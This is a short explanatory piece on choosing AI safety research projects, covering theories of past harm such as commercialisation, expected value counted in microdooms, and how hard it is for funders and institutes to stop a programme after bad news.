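Dickens advises people starting a career to first have a theory of why past safety work did harm, which is an easy way to get some of this information. His own theory is that commercialisation caused the harm, which is a reason to prefer theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies sell products. People can use such a theory to sort projects before doing them. In the example, it would be worth about 2 microdooms if it sorted them correctly three times out of four, and nothing if it did little better than chance. A theory built to explain RLHF will fit RLHF, so a newcomer should also test it on cases that weren't used to form it.

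Information is useful only to people who will act on it. One forum essay argues for continuing safety research even when its value is uncertain, because it is much easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because it can be very hard to stop something once people earn their living from it, especially if only experts in the work can judge it. The essay's author called this objection very reasonable.

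The example can show how much depends on the answer. Suppose the bold project has only a 45% chance of helping, so that it adds 1 microdoom on average, but its sign will become clear before it has had any effect. If the researcher then has a probability s of actually switching after bad news, the average is

−1 + 6.05 × s.

Starting the bold project is better than starting the modest one only if s is above about a third. A single researcher with savings and other job offers might reach that easily, but an institute with 50 employees and a five-year grant might not, and some of its leaders may sincerely believe that the bad news is wrong. A funder could raise s by agreeing in advance what evidence would end the grant, and by asking someone whose salary doesn't depend on the grant to judge that evidence.

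The calculation also assumes that evidence of harm arrives early enough to stop the programme before developers adopt its methods. Stopping a programme prevents its future harm, but nobody can withdraw a method that developers already use.
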